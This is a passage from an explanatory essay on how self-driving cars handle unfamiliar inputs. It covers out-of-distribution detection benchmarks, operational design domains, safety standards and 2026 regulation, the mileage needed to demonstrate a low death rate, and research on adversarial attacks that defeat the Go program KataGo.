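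Images unfamiliar to a sign classifier can be near its training data, like a new design of warning sign, or far from it, like a photograph of a kitchen. Cars will mostly meet near cases, but Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) complain in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that many benchmarks use far ones. They built tests from ImageNet and a collection of photographs of places, and sorted categories into familiar and unfamiliar by how similar their meanings were to those in the training set. A method's performance depended on how they sorted the categories. On near images, confidence-based methods sometimes beat methods that train a separate classifier to spot unfamiliar inputs.

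*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) graded new categories by difficulty. Every model's detection got worse as difficulty increased, and was close to chance at the hardest level. A good average can therefore hide whole categories that a model hardly ever flags, though the hardest level is difficult by design and doesn't show how often cars would meet such cases. According to the same paper, scores on ImageNet-O, an older test set, don't reflect any model's general ability to detect unfamiliar images. Its makers chose images to fool ResNet-50, so that model looks especially bad on it.

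These methods share a weakness because the score comes from the same network whose judgement is in doubt. A network that recognises stop signs mainly by their redness may give an unfamiliar red sign a high score for the same reason that it mislabels the sign. Most of the wrong labels given to the faded-looking poster of 2017 had confidence scores high enough to pass even a strict threshold.

A car should read a stickered stop sign and stop, not just flag it, because the sign isn't a new kind of object. The same is true of a stop sign in fog. *OpenOOD v1.5* covers this problem in a version of its test that counts corrupted photographs of familiar categories as familiar, so a method that rejects anything blurred or foggy will do badly on it.

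### Keeping to known conditions

A company that can't list every hazard can still limit where its cars drive. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of new United Nations rules, lists what a manufacturer has to specify in an operational design domain: geographic limits, types of road and their speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users the car may meet.

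Some of these limits are easy to check while driving. A satellite position and a map show whether the car is in its permitted area and on a permitted type of road, and a clock shows whether it is dark. Weather is harder to check, because the car has to judge it with sensors that the weather may be impairing. Software can look for low contrast, lidar reflections from raindrops, or fewer landmarks than the map shows. These checks can also fail, as Tesla's did in glare and dust.

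A car can check only the limits that somebody wrote down. A stop sign with four stickers on it, on a mapped street on a sunny afternoon, meets every condition in the manufacturer's description of the domain. Restricting the domain reduces unfamiliar inputs from weather and geography but does little about strange events on ordinary streets. Companies sometimes discover a missing limit only after something has gone wrong, as Waymo did with floods.

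Once a car detects that it is leaving its domain, it needs a safe response. The contents list of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has separate headings for driving at the boundaries of the domain and for the minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a safe state, usually a stop. Stopping is a good response in a quiet street but can be dangerous in a motorway lane. UN experts have also been drafting guidance on operation outside the domain, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a compromise over its wording.

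### Standards and law in late 2026

Two safety standards deal with hazards that nobody has listed. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera and network that fail to recognise a pedestrian. It divides driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers have to make the known hazardous scenarios safe enough, then search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, though the standard gives them no way to confirm that they have found everything.

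UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The standard sets no pass mark for driving performance. An assessor checks whether the argument covers the relevant hazards and whether the evidence supports it. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. A related document, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation*, also gives guidance on safety after cars go on sale, but exempts systems already in use or development when it was published.

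The law varies by country. In the European Union, approval authorities or their technical services assess fully automated vehicles against detailed specifications (amended text on EUR-Lex). According to a summary by the French transport directorate, DGITM (2022), the system has to handle every reasonably foreseeable critical situation within its domain. The objects and events it may have to recognise include road signs, roadworks and police officers. Similarly, a UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires that the system not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" (text on Lexploria, a legal database).

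These duties don't extend to situations that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, though what counts as foreseeable can change. Stickers on a stop sign might have been an unforeseeable hazard in 2010, but a manufacturer would find that hard to claim now that so many experiments have been published.

The United States, China, Japan, Britain, the European Union and other countries established a UN technical regulation on automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to session records reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system, test their cars in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, submit a safety case, and monitor the cars after sale. The regulation contains general duties, such as not causing a collision, but Sidley notes that the draft set no numerical performance requirements. It therefore sets no limit on how many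 signs a car may misread.

The UN rules were not yet in force in late 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expected them to take effect in January 2027, and that they don't cover driver assistance. They therefore won't apply to systems like Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which needs an attentive driver. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement, including the United States, decides through its own process what to adopt. In March, Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not write the text into its regulations, and noted that the country had no comparable federal rule. China has published its own mandatory standard, but according to GlobalAutoRegs it doesn't apply to new vehicle types until 1 July 2027.

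A safety case is a sensible way to deal with hazards that no regulator can list, because the manufacturer has to explain why it thinks it has searched for hazards thoroughly enough. But a well-organised safety case can still omit the hazard that matters. The duty to monitor cars after sale partly remedies this by helping manufacturers learn about hazards they left out.

### 272 million miles

Evidence from driving has the advantage that nobody has to list the hazards in advance, because the road supplies them. Let $r$ be a death rate per mile, low enough that deaths are rare. If the car's true rate is $r$ and each mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is

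$$(1-r)^n\approx e^{-rn}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $r$, the car has to drive far enough that a car with rate $r$ would have at most a 5% chance of avoiding a death. So $e^{-rn}$ must be no more than 0.05, which gives

$$n\geq\frac{\ln 20}{r}\approx\frac{3.0}{r}$$

Kalra and Paddock used the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. NHTSA (2026) estimates the 2025 rate at 1.10, for which the formula gives 272 million miles.

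Partial figures for 2026 don't change the required mileage much. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the first-quarter rate at 0.99, which would require 303 million miles, but one quarter isn't a fair substitute for a year. The National Safety Council counts separately, and its *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* estimates a rate of 1.12 for the first half of the year, which would require 267 million.

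These distances apply only if nobody dies. After one death, the fleet would need a total of about 431 million miles to support the same claim. Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes many more miles. If its true death rate were 20% below the human rate, Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference.

At the time of these calculations, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. CTV News cites an estimate of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025. If each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 272 million miles in about 11 months. That distance is now feasible, but the cars run several companies' software, so their miles can't simply be added together. Even a fleet that size would take nearly four decades to reach 11 billion miles.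 These cars also already carry the public, so their miles can't show that a car is safe before its release.

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates faster. Kalra and Paddock calculate that self-driving cars would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury to demonstrate a rate no higher than the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Waymo's comparisons with human drivers can therefore be more informative about injuries than about deaths. But a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, because the rare errors that kill people may differ from the common ones that cause minor injuries.

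### When the software changes

The calculation assumes that every mile tests the same car. If one company ran all 8,000 robotaxis and updated their software every month, each version would drive about 24 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles would show only that the version's death rate was below 12.5 per 100 million miles, which is more than 11 times the national rate.

Some of the miles driven before a software update should still count, because most updates leave most of the software unchanged. Counting all of them would overstate the evidence, though. One update led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses, and their good behaviour before it did not predict how they would handle that situation afterwards.

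*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock's approach ignores everything except the miles. Companies take many precautions before a car goes on the road, and the post recommends asking how much driving adds to the confidence they already had. For instance, suppose that engineers are 90% sure that a car's death rate is 0.3 per 100 million miles, and think there is a 10% chance that a serious flaw makes it 5. After 50 million miles without a death, the probability of the flaw falls to about 1%:

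$$\frac{0.1\,e^{-2.5}}{0.1\,e^{-2.5}+0.9\,e^{-0.15}}\approx0.01$$

If the miles were the only evidence, the same drive would show only that the fatality rate was below 6 per 100 million miles. The method supports a much stronger conclusion from the same distance, but only because the engineers started out 90% sure. If that confidence came from tests of conditions they had thought of, the open-world argument applies to it too. They also considered only two possible rates, and a flaw that killed someone every 100 million miles would probably have gone unnoticed during the drive.

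An attacker undermines the calculation more completely, because the miles were driven on roads where almost nobody was attacking cars. If nobody put up a deceptive poster during 272 million miles, the record contains no evidence about deceptive posters. The death rate could rise quickly if someone published a pattern that worked on a popular car, even with no change to the car or the roads. A certificate can rule out attacks regardless of how often they happen, but only those within its stated set of changes.

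### Go programs that lose to weak players

The board game Go can be used to test whether great skill and simple repairs are enough to make a program robust when the rules are completely known. Two players take turns placing stones, and a connected group is captured when the opponent occupies every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far better than any person.

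For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained another program solely to beat KataGo. Their program could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters. It learned to set up positions in which KataGo's stones form a large loop and then capture the whole loop, a tactic that works because KataGo doesn't recognise the danger in time. It won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo. It isn't good at Go in general, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs easily defeat such programs. One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, learned the tactic and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The attack could still succeed when KataGo had enough computing time to look ahead up to ten million times per move.

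Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, expected such a weakness to be easy to fix in Go. KataGo could lose some skill and still play well, an attacker could make only legal moves, and people could explain the trick to a beginner. The researchers wanted a program that would never make a losing blunder a person would avoid, and that an attacker trained with little compute could not reliably beat.

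Tseng and colleagues studied three repairs to KataGo. Its developer had already made the first by adding positions from the known attack to its training. For the second, the team ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the old design had caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each repaired program.

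| Repaired program | New attack | Times the program looked ahead per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known positions, December 2023 | Trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on known positions, December 2023 | New version of the loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on known positions, May 2024 | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
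| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained loop attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The first repair stopped the original attack, and after the nine rounds the defender won nearly all its games against the attackers it had trained on. The separately trained attacker won almost no games when the program looked further ahead. But none of the repairs withstood every new attack. Most of the reliable attacks still used a loop, but changed its size or the stones inside it in ways that would hardly trouble a person. Training the two-stone attacker took 6% as much computation as training the program it beat.

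Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against itself may rarely see these loops, so it can learn a rule for judging groups that works in normal games but fails when loops appear. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still cited the attacks on KataGo as evidence of flaws in programs trained this way. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a much wider range of attacks might work, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes a quicker search for situations where a trained program fails, and it doesn't require training an opponent.

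### From the board to the road

The Go results most resemble those for road signs when the attacks are deliberate. In both cases, a system with a good average score makes errors that a person would easily avoid, and training against a known attack leaves it open to a variant. Attacks also transfer between Go programs, though only weakly without further training of the attacker. The original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the new vision transformer, similar to its success rate against other programs such as ELF OpenGo. Systems without cameras can fail in these ways too. KataGo receives the exact position of every stone, so blur, poor light and faint patterns can't explain its mistakes.

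But Go attackers have advantages that someone with a sticker lacks. They can run the target's network as often as they like and practise over many games, whereas the researchers in the rooftop tests had to design their patterns on other models, and most of the patterns failed. A Go attacker can also respond to each of the program's moves, while a sticker stays the same as the car approaches.

The consequences of an error differ too. If KataGo misjudges a large group, it may lose the game, and it has no outside help. A crash is far more serious than a lost game, but a car that misreads a sign may still have a map, a lidar or a driver to prevent one.

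Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings than in Go. This inference is reasonable for attackers who can study a car and try again, but weaker for snow, faded paint and foreign signs, because nobody chooses them to exploit a particular network's mistakes. A Go program that played only ordinary opponents would hardly ever lose to a cyclic attack, and most of the signs a car passes are ordinary too.
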